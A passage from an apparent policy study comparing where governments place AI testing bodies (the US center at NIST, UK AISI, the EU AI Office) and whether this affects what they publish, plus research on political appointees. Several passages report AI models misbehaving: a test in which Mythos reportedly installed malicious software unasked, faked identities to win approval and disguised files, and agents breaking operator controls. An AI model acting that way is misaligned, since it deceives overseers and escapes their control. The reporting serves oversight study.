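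The US also continued to cooperate internationally. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. By July 2026 the network had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the US still one of its ten members, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Despite the new name, the members were publishing guidance on how to evaluate AI, which had been a large part of the network's purpose.

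The scientists kept their methods, while the leaders above them took more control over which models the center wrote about and what the public learned. This pattern fits partial delegation, which the theory allows for.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. He was out of the job within days, and accounts differ on who made that decision and whether he had properly started.

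Mitchell (2026) gave the department's version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Unnamed sources told her that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The story originally said Burns would leave the center, which suggests he was already there, but the site later changed that wording.

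The Washington Post, as summarized by MeriTalk, gave a different account, in which officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. The Post's account also relies on unnamed sources, but it includes a reason for the removal, which the department's version doesn't. Axios and AP also described Burns as having briefly held the job.

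Hesitating over Burns was reasonable because the center tests Anthropic's models, and a director who had just left the company might favor it or appear to. Neither account mentions this concern, which would have been obvious before the department chose him because his career was public. If the Post is right, Commerce either didn't consult the White House properly or consulted people who didn't check his background.

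The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A department spokesman praised his "scientific leadership". Fall resigned about three months later. According to Axios, an unnamed Commerce official claimed that his appointment had always been temporary.

The evidence for this claim is mixed. In its April statement, the department called Fall the center's next director and did not suggest that he was filling in. But the official said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, so a search may have been under way before Fall resigned. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but AP found in November that the center still had no permanent director and that Raman was doing the job in addition to his own.

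Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had the scientific background to lead the center but not enough time. He had become NIST's director only on June 30 and also had to run the rest of a large laboratory. Because he held both jobs, the center had no separate head who could object to instructions from NIST, let alone from the Commerce Department.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, created both the voluntary arrangement for early access to models and a second center of expertise on AI testing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, described the second center in a letter his office released later that month.

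By Budd's account, the order directed the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The same agencies would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. Budd does not list the Commerce Secretary among the officials in charge.

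On paper, the order left room for the center, whose mission is to lead unclassified evaluations and whose work on biological and chemical weapons falls outside a process that measures cyber capability. But cyber was one of the center's main subjects, and a company with a new model might not know which agency to call. According to Gizmodo's summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. The *Journal* described the order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

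There was a good argument for involving the NSA, because its staff know far more than NIST's about how foreign governments break into networks, and much of that knowledge is secret. It is less clear why using that knowledge required new leadership, since the TRAINS taskforce already brought the NSA and CISA together with the center, and the president could have added a classified program to the taskforce. A likely explanation is that the White House wanted agencies closer to national security to set the threshold and control the results.

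### The publication halt

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Journal* reported the halt to the center's public model reviews. Everything about the instruction, including Cairncross's part in giving it, comes from unnamed sources. Gizmodo received no immediate comment from the White House or the center. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

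Cairncross worked in the White House and had no formal authority over a laboratory in the Commerce Department. If the report is right, the center took an order about its publications from someone outside its chain of command.

The stated reason was security. Officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. One of these models was Mythos, which Anthropic had at first released only to a limited group of organizations. Attackers could learn from a public report which model best suits their purposes or which safeguards are easiest to get around. A developer or a foreign state could also learn how the government tests for such dangers and prepare for the tests.

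The center's next assessment makes this reasoning harder to judge, because it was an odd report to release if the aim was to avoid pointing attackers to useful tools. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on July 17, covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. It reports that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits and that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

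The best defense of the difference is that GLM-5.2 was already public, so attackers could try it and businesses needed a warning. An American company that shares an unreleased model, by contrast, does so in confidence and can still fix it. That would justify delaying reports on American models until their release, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the reports afterwards.

The center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, included findings that an administration wanting only bad news about China would have had reason to cut, so it doesn't look like propaganda. The center judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest downloadable model at the time, and that it might resist attacks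 better than other Chinese models of its kind.

But the choice of subject still favored American companies, whose models appeared in the assessment mainly as the standard that a Chinese rival failed to reach. The assessment showed where GLM-5.2's safeguards were worse, but not whether the American safeguards were good enough. It also didn't help businesses choose between two American products.

Senator Budd objected to the halt partly because he thought it hurt American interests. In his letter of June 26 he praised the center's reports on DeepSeek, which he said let developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He also argued that open findings help other researchers, and asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two agencies to work together. He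 addressed the letter to the two White House officials and sent copies to Lutnick, Bessent and three others.

The letter shows that opposition to the halt wasn't confined to Trump's critics. AP reported that by August, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped. The public record doesn't show whether Budd's letter was connected to the release of the GLM-5.2 assessment.

### A new name and a subject that came back

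On September 29, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its opening, reproduced in *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on the conservative site RedState, argues that today's systems have outgrown the term. The order required agencies to use "super intelligence" in official communications and documents other than statutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. By October 12, Reuters was calling the center by its new name. The NSA's AI unit appeared under a similar name, the Super Intelligence Security Center.

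The same day, leaders of large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, check their own controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. None of the four commitments, as RedState reproduced them, gives the center a role. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked AP what role government testing would play if companies set up their own systems and chose their own evaluators.

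On October 16 the center published guidance on misbehaving AI agents with NSA and CISA, two of the agencies that had gained from the June order. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting an "SI control incident". This is an incident in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's controls. Under the practices, companies should be able to shut the agent down, and they should check and strengthen its containment before they let it resume. The practices also include notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

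This is close to the subject that the center seemed to have dropped in 2025. Its official list of "demonstrable risks" doesn't mention AI systems that escape human control. Then companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed cases in which their agents had misbehaved, and control became a practical problem for the government. The center was able to respond even though its name didn't include "safety" and its leaders had been hostile to the word. Outside events can also change a testing body's priorities, whatever its host or political leaders want.

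The guidance also shows that the center could still work with the NSA and CISA. In November, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* described further plans, following a workshop with more than 400 participants, to update NIST's advice on incidents. The center was still helping to write guidance for companies, but there was much less public evidence about what it had found in their models.

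### The move toward the White House

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the government's efforts. Its four leaders all come from outside the Commerce Department: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*.

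The report of the plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House came eight days later. As CNA relayed it, the report relied on two unnamed officials. A senior Commerce official described Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier, and a White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had made the move necessary.

Both sources had reasons to tell the story their way. An invitation makes Lutnick look like a willing partner rather than a secretary who lost control of his own office, while a complaint about coordination makes the White House look like it was solving a problem. But the dates are informative, because six months before October was April, when Burns lost the job. If the Commerce official is right, the two White House men were already helping to run the center when Cairncross reportedly told it to stop publishing, and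 the chain of command changed months before any plan to move staff became public.

The informal reporting line that AP described on November 8 is weaker than a transfer of staff. AP's account also rests on unnamed sources, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions. Two separate news reports support some kind of reporting line to the White House, but neither establishes how it works. Cairncross's departure in November makes it even less clear who gives the instructions.

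AP also described the center as an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, which is wrong, at least formally, because the center is part of NIST. The October guidance calls it NIST's center, and the GLM-5.2 assessment has NIST's name on its title page. Budd called it a component of NIST, and the department put NIST's director in charge when Fall left. AP's own story refers to the head of the center's "parent institute", which can only be NIST. The center answers to both NIST and the department and, if the reports about the White House are accurate, now to the White House as well.

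### Coordination, money and trust

The administration had a coordination problem. By October, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, two White House offices and the new force all had some responsibility for AI. Companies and foreign governments needed to know who could speak for the United States, and a testing center would be of little use if it learned of the government's requests to companies from the newspapers. In September, for example, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until an American review was complete (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

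But the administration had created much of this crowding itself, since the June order and the new force added agencies to a field where the center already worked. It could also have improved coordination by telling the other agencies to work through the center. Moving the center's leaders into the White House solves the problem and also gives the White House more control over findings, which may have been part of the appeal.

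Being close to the president could plausibly bring the center more money, because a White House that relies on a testing team has a reason to ask Congress to fund it. There is no sign of this so far. White House officials may have begun helping to run the center in April 2026, and seven months later its budget was still $10 million. That is too soon for a fair test, because Congress sets the center's funding once a year. A larger request in the next budget would be stronger evidence than a promise of more money.

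The main fear is that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. None of the accounts of the center describes this happening. The evidence concerns which findings are published, who leads the center and whom its staff answer to. These matter a great deal, but a government can withhold a report without changing it, and the scientists may have kept full control over their results. But outsiders can't check unpublished reports, so the halt removed the best evidence the administration could have offered against the suspicion.

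Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a matter for national security officials overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He has a point about the shift toward national security, but the US center's reporting line didn't start it. The US center already prioritized security, weapons and competition with China when it was firmly in the Commerce Department.

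### How much the host explains

The American case shows most clearly how quickly political change can affect a safety body when appointees lead its host. Lutnick changed the center's name and mission less than five months after Trump's inauguration, without a vote in Congress. A director lost his job within days. The reported halt to publication came a week after an executive order that, according to Budd's summary, gave the classified work to other agencies. All of this happened without moving the center out of NIST, and NIST's reputation for neutral measurement did not visibly slow the changes.

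The center's move toward national security was probably due partly to advances in AI, not only to Trump. AI models became much better at hacking between 2024 and 2026, and another president might also have kept some results secret after seeing what Mythos could do. The Biden administration had already put the NSA on the center's taskforce.

The United States also has no second center to compare with this one. An office inside the NSA would probably have published even less. A separate agency might have kept its director longer, or might have lost its budget because no cabinet secretary would defend it.

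A center housed in a laboratory like NIST can have the protections this one lacked. Without moving the center, Congress could have given its director a fixed term, written its mission into law, or required it to publish its findings after a set delay.

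## Comparing countries: the UK, the EU and other AI safety bodies

No statute protects UK AISI, and on paper it has always been closer to elected leaders than the US center. Yet it kept publishing unfavorable findings about leading companies' models through the summer of 2026, when the US center had reportedly received orders to stop. This suggests that closeness to politicians is not enough on its own to silence a testing body.

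### From Downing Street to the Cabinet Office

The British body began with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's interest in AI. In 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, he remembered them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. His government announced a £100 million taskforce that April, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

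The institute became a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created earlier in 2023. It stayed there after Labour won the July 2024 election.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT on his first day. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The document also announced a new AI Taskforce at the center of government to lead on AI strategy. Four months later, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

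Hogarth, then still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganizations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time. Both men worried about disruption, and Raconteur doesn't report either of them fearing that the prime minister would interfere with the science. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that critics feared a weaker focus on AI safety, but it also said the change gave AI a stronger position at the center of government.

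Burnham could move the institute so easily because no statute had created it. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give it statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). When an MP called voluntary commitments insufficient in 2026, a minister gave a similar answer and pointed to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

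Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that make the most advanced models. In November 2026, Burnham was still asking those companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with testing. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions only one bill, which concerns cyber security and contains no announced change to the institute's legal status.

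### Hiring, pay and money

The Centre for Future Generations described the institute as a "startup within government", inspired by lessons from the COVID pandemic. Within 81 days of its founding, the original taskforce had published a progress report, hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, and brought Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, onto its advisory board.

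Ordinary civil service salaries would have made this kind of hiring difficult. The institute can add an allowance for technical talent, and its 2025 job advertisements offered the most senior researchers about £145,000, roughly half of it from the allowance. AI companies can pay far more, so the institute still depends on people who want the work for reasons other than money. Xander Davies, who leads one of its teams, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, another reprint of the New York Times story. This fits Gailmard and Patty's prediction that experts who care about policy will accept lower pay if they have enough freedom.

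By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It received £240 million in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*. The government then promised another £120 million in its October 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

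The British budget is unusually large even among safety bodies outside the US. ADM+S's *Red warning light*, a commentary from an Australian research center, puts Singapore's budget at about A$11 million a year and Canada's at about A$50 million over five years. The US center's $10 million is small for a country with so many AI companies but close to what some other governments spend.

The extra £120 million came three months after the institute moved closer to the prime minister, which is consistent with the argument for closeness. But it also followed months of security incidents involving AI agents. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in a common programming language. The government might have given the institute more money that week whichever department it was in.

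### What the 2025 renaming changed

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The department also announced a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

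Sunak's original plan was broader. In 2023 he promised that the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all" (McKeon, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, 2025). Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff had always had (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

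He was probably right about most of the research. Four months before the renaming, Araujo and colleagues reported that some analysts were criticizing the first AI safety institutes for potentially neglecting fairness and bias. Hogarth also said that the institute had focused on security from the start, although as its chair he had reason to present the minister's decision as continuity. The government seems to have dropped a subject that the institute had promised to study but had never made a priority.

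The AI Security Institute also kept working on risks that have little to do with ordinary crime. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute was studying capabilities that could help AI evade human control, and how likely models are to take actions their developers don't want (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It supports the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a subject related to misinformation, which was on Sunak's original list.

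Some critics still saw a real change. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that the defense partnership showed that the government was turning toward using frontier AI in defense and national security. The partnership could influence which risks the institute studies first, even if its other projects continue.

The US center made a similar turn toward security less than four months later. The two bodies had different hosts, and their governments came from opposite sides of politics, so their hosts probably didn't cause the shift. Both governments may have been reacting to increasingly dangerous models. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. Kyle announced the new name days after a summit in Paris where Vice President JD Vance had criticized heavy regulation of AI. Kyle's department also made a point of mentioning freedom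 of speech, which was more a complaint in American politics than a subject of British research.

The bodies differed more in which work they kept. UK AISI continued to work openly on loss of control, while the US center's official list of risks left it out. Each body's placement in government might explain this difference, but so might the people it had hired and what its government was willing to discuss.

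### Publishing bad news

In April 2026, UK AISI released findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute was the only government organization outside the US with access to Mythos for safety testing. The Indian Express reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that its staff had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

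In August, Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* described a test in which Mythos reportedly tried to install malicious software without specific instructions. It created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, then rewrote files to make them look harmless. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. In September, the institute published further findings on unsanctioned actions by leading companies' models.

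UK AISI doesn't publish everything it finds. It reports problems to the companies, and in a March 2026 answer the minister credited it with identifying many vulnerabilities that developers fixed before release. When its staff showed a *New York Times* reporter that they could get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, the newspaper agreed not to name the system. Outsiders therefore can't tell how representative the institute's published findings are.

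British ministers can also tolerate bad news about OpenAI or Anthropic more easily than American officials can. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it, and Britain has no independent frontier AI company. A damaging result can even help ministers by showing why the institute deserves its budget. They still have something to lose, because the government wants AI companies to invest in Britain. On the same day it renamed the institute, DSIT announced an agreement with Anthropic, partly to explore using Anthropic's models in public services.

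The institute's most prominent warning leaves its degree of independence unclear. On November 29, 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. They warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked them to publish the letter the next day.

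This was a frank warning, but it was also useful to the prime minister, who quoted it to a parliamentary committee when he announced that AI safety would top the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A letter telling him he was exaggerating the danger would have been a much better test of whether the institute can publish what he doesn't want to hear.

The institute has shown a few small signs of independence. While chair, Hogarth publicly criticized Burnham's reorganization. In September, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute acknowledged in a published letter that no organization outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. That was awkward for a government that presents the institute as a world leader in testing.

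Parliament has had more trouble reaching the institute than the prime minister has. On September 7, 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The abolition of DSIT that month may explain the delay. Still, if members of Parliament struggle to arrange a meeting with the institute's staff, they can do little to check whether ministers are influencing its work.

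### Access to American models

UK AISI depends on US companies, which the US government can ask to stop cooperating. Two anonymous sources told Politico that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a delay in September 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this with Burnham in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

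Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* said this reversed a White House ban and followed lobbying by Narayan. British ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access, as The Indian Express noted, so it isn't clear how much access the institute had lost. Narayan said he was very confident about future testing but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

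This episode supports the case for placing testers close to political leaders. A minister who attends cabinet can negotiate with the White House, while the head of a standards laboratory would probably struggle to get a meeting. But wherever Britain places its institute, it cannot guarantee access to American models. If companies expected the White House to punish them for cooperating, the institute's good reputation might not be enough to persuade them.

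### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate those models itself and fine companies that break the rules. The office also helps write codes of practice and evaluates models for "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. Its initial budget was €46.5 million, which the Commission took from existing budgets.

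The AI Office is part of DG Connect, the Commission's digital department, which also promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. One unit in the office is responsible for safety, while others work on innovation, robotics and socially useful applications of AI. The office's technical staff therefore face pressure both to promote AI and to keep it safe.

Enforcement changes what counts as useful research. A scientist may want to publish an early result so that others can criticize it, but a lawyer preparing a case may want to keep it confidential until the evidence can withstand a challenge in court. The scientist also has less reason to study a risk that the law doesn't cover.

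The duty to promote European AI could affect which companies the office examines most closely. A harsh finding against a promising European developer would embarrass a department that wants European AI to succeed, while a similar finding against an American developer might lead to accusations of protectionism. These are reasons to watch the office's choices, but they aren't evidence that anyone has influenced a result.

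The AI Act also gives the office some protection. A commissioner can't quietly abandon the subject, because that would require the EU to change the law. If the Commission fines a company, it must give reasons, and the company can challenge the decision in court. This could make unwelcome technical findings public even when the department would prefer a private settlement.

The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 that the AI Office was not really an AI safety institute. The Commission had designed it around the AI Act and added the safety institute role later. The Centre suggested that a new scientific institution, such as a "CERN for AI", might do the safety research better and leave the office to enforce the law. CERN is a European particle physics laboratory that many governments fund together.

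The European Commission presents the AI Office's combined roles as a strength. It describes the office as the EU's center of AI expertise, responsible for implementing the AI Act and encouraging the development and use of trustworthy AI. There is a practical case for combining these roles, because experts in AI testing are scarce and a regulator that can't test models must trust somebody else's results. A separate laboratory would help most if the office still had enough scientists to understand and challenge the laboratory's findings.

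Australia has combined similar tasks. Its government put the country's AI safety institute in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and asked it to monitor risks and help ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. The institute's record could eventually help show whether the EU's difficulties come from mixing these tasks or from the way the Commission works.

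### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and France

The early work of the Asian and French bodies matched their hosts' interests fairly well. Japan's institute, which the Centre for Future Generations describes as part of an agency that promotes information technology, studied how to design and carry out evaluations and what standards might be possible. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, a university research center that works with the country's media and communications authority, studied testing and safer model design. It also studied ways to show where AI-generated content comes from, an obvious interest for a media authority.

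South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. The first heads of the institutes in Singapore and South Korea were university professors, while the first head of the EU AI Office was a career Commission official. The leaders' backgrounds also suit the hosts, but this may not be an effect of placement, since a government that wants a research institute will naturally choose both a research host and a researcher to run it.

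In France, Inria and LNE developed new evaluations and planned a recurring evaluation campaign. One would expect a metrology laboratory like LNE to test regularly under the same conditions. But national policy also influenced the French program. Araujo and colleagues noted that France gave innovation more weight than the first institutes did and turned the next international AI Safety Summit into an AI Action Summit.

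In January 2025, France brought its evaluators together in a national institute, INESIA, and added a security body above them. INESIA is under both the economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. It includes Inria, LNE and the national cybersecurity agency. The government didn't create a new legal entity, so the scientists stayed in their existing organizations.

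France's security secretariat coordinates scientists employed elsewhere, so it probably has less influence over their careers and publications than a normal host would. France is therefore a poor test of the prediction that a testing body run by a security agency will move toward classified threats and publish less. It may be a model for governments that want security officials to advise scientists without employing them.

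By autumn 2024, none of these bodies had a record of publishing unfavourable findings about leading models. The Centre for Future Generations found that only UK AISI, among the network's members, had published evaluations by then. The others may have published none because their hosts were cautious, but most were also less than a year old and had far less money than UK AISI. The table compares the bodies on the points where enough information is public. The US and UK rows describe late 2026. The others describe autumn 2024, except for Singapore's budget, which is more recent.

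| Body and host | Leadership | Budget | Main subjects | Bad news about leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center, in NIST | No permanent director | About $10 million a year | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Mainly about Chinese models since 2025 |
| UK AISI, in the Cabinet Office | Two directors; same chair from 2023 to at least July 2026 | About £66 million a year before the latest increase | Security, crime, loss of control, persuasion | Published through September 2026 |
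| EU AI Office, in DG Connect | Career Commission official | €46.5 million to set up | Systemic risk, codes of practice, AI Act | None by autumn 2024 |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, with the media authority | University professor | About A$11 million a year | Testing, model design, origin of content | None by autumn 2024 |
| Japan's institute, in an IT agency | Head appointed in February 2024 | Unclear | Designing evaluations, possible standards | None by autumn 2024 |
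| France's center, at Inria and LNE | Joint project | Unclear | New evaluations, regular testing campaigns | None by autumn 2024 |

### Does a place in a ministry politicize testing?

Placing testers in a ministry may increase the risk of political interference, but it clearly isn't enough to cause it. UK AISI worked directly under ministers, moved even closer to the prime minister and continued to publish. The US center had a respected laboratory between it and the Commerce Secretary, but officials still reportedly stopped its public reviews.

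Money explains part of the difference, because UK AISI can afford to test more models and write more reports. But the US center published few findings in 2026 mostly because of decisions about what to release, which a larger budget wouldn't have changed.

The staff may matter more, because many of the British institute's researchers could get better-paid jobs at AI companies, and ministers who suppressed their work would risk losing them. They also care enough about AI risk to accept government pay, which should make them more likely to object. However, the US center also employed capable scientists, and nothing in the public record suggests that their objections stopped the halt.

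UK AISI published damaging findings even though it depends on companies for access. It may have been able to do so because companies value its testing or because refusing access would look bad. The September dispute suggests that White House pressure threatened its access more than the companies' embarrassment did.

National custom probably helped too. Permanent civil servants run most of the British government, and ministers can't normally fill an office with their own supporters after an election. Hogarth stayed as chair under three prime ministers from two parties. De Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was running the institute under a Labour government in 2026. In Washington, Collin Burns lost the directorship within days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

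The governing parties' policies best explain the difference in publication. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and Burnham later made it a central part of his foreign policy. Both benefited from an institute that could find problems in powerful models. The Trump administration wanted American companies to beat their Chinese rivals, so reports on the weaknesses of American models were less useful to it. On this view, UK AISI has been free to publish largely because its findings served its government's aims.

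The institute's findings may not always suit the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for spreading AI through the civil service as well as for the institute that tests it. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that the government had just given to thousands of officials, publishing that finding promptly would be much stronger evidence of independence than any of the institute's reports on Mythos, because it would embarrass the Cabinet Office itself.

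## Statistical studies and surveys of government agencies

Older government agencies offer much larger samples than the few AI safety bodies. Researchers have compared hundreds of American government programs, thousands of Norwegian officials and the budget forecasts of 33 countries. This research doesn't cover AI safety bodies, but it measures several effects that the delegation models predict.

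### Appointees and career managers

In 2002, George W. Bush's administration began grading federal programs with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). Agency staff and examiners from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program. The answers gave four scores between 0 and 100, which OMB combined into a total. Results counted for 50 percent of the total, purpose and design for 20 percent, management for 20 percent, and strategic planning for 10 percent.

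Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, used these scores to examine whether political appointees run programs worse than career officials do. (The Pendleton Act of 1883 created the merit-based American civil service.) He identified the 245 bureau chiefs responsible for the first 614 programs that OMB graded. Nearly three-quarters of them were political appointees.

Programs run by career officials averaged 69.6 points, and those run by Senate-confirmed appointees averaged 63.5. Programs run by appointees in the Senior Executive Service, a corps of managers who rank below the Senate-confirmed officials, had the lowest average, 58.7. The differences were largest in the score for results, where career officials led the two groups of appointees by about 9 and 17 points.

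Because appointees might have harder jobs, Lewis controlled for the program's type and budget, the number of programs in the bureau, and the politics of the period when the program began. The average graded program under a Senate-confirmed appointee had a budget of $2.2 billion, compared with $411 million under a career official. With these controls, appointees' programs still scored 5 to 6 points lower. The standard error was about 2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points.

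Lewis estimated that this modest gap would move a program from the 5th percentile to the 10th, or from the 90th to the 95th. The gap was no longer statistically significant when he used OMB's five verbal grades, from "ineffective" to "effective", with the full set of controls. He trusted the verbal grades less because they contain less information and are easier to manipulate.

Experience seems to explain much of the gap. Career officials had led their bureaus for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees, and 71% of them had worked in the bureau before, compared with 25% of appointees. Lewis estimated that earlier work in the bureau added 4 to 5 points to a program's score, and that another ten months in charge added 2 to 2.5. Advanced degrees and private-sector management experience, which were more common among appointees, made no measurable difference.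 The estimates for experience became smaller and less certain when he compared bureaus within the same department, but they still suggest a disadvantage for the US center, which went through two directors from outside in 2026.

Bureau chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14.5 points higher on purpose and design, probably because they knew how to describe a program in terms that OMB would accept. This advantage did not carry over to the total score. An AI safety body might use such a director to defend its budget if someone else handled the testing.

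### Can a White House office grade fairly?

OMB works for the president, so its examiners may have had political reasons to raise or lower a score. Lewis argued that any favoritism would probably help appointees, because the president had chosen them and their failures would reflect badly on him. In that case, the real gap would be larger than the measured one.

But examiners could also have marked down programs that a Republican president disliked, whoever ran them. Some evidence supports this. In Lewis's data, programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, although this estimate was only borderline significant. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* cites other studies in which liberal agencies and programs did worse in the reviews.

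Appointees could also have wanted some of these programs to fail. If that explained the gap, the gap should have shrunk when Lewis excluded the programs that Democrats had created while they controlled both Congress and the presidency, but it grew.

It is harder to rule out that presidents choose appointees for particular kinds of bureaus. Lewis tested for this and found no sign that it had distorted his estimates, but such tests depend on assumptions that are hard to verify. In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis (2010) extended the research to 1,016 programs, added new corrections for the weaknesses of the scores, and found that programs did worse under appointees who came from the president's campaign or party. This suggests that the reason for choosing an appointee matters as well as the type of appointment.

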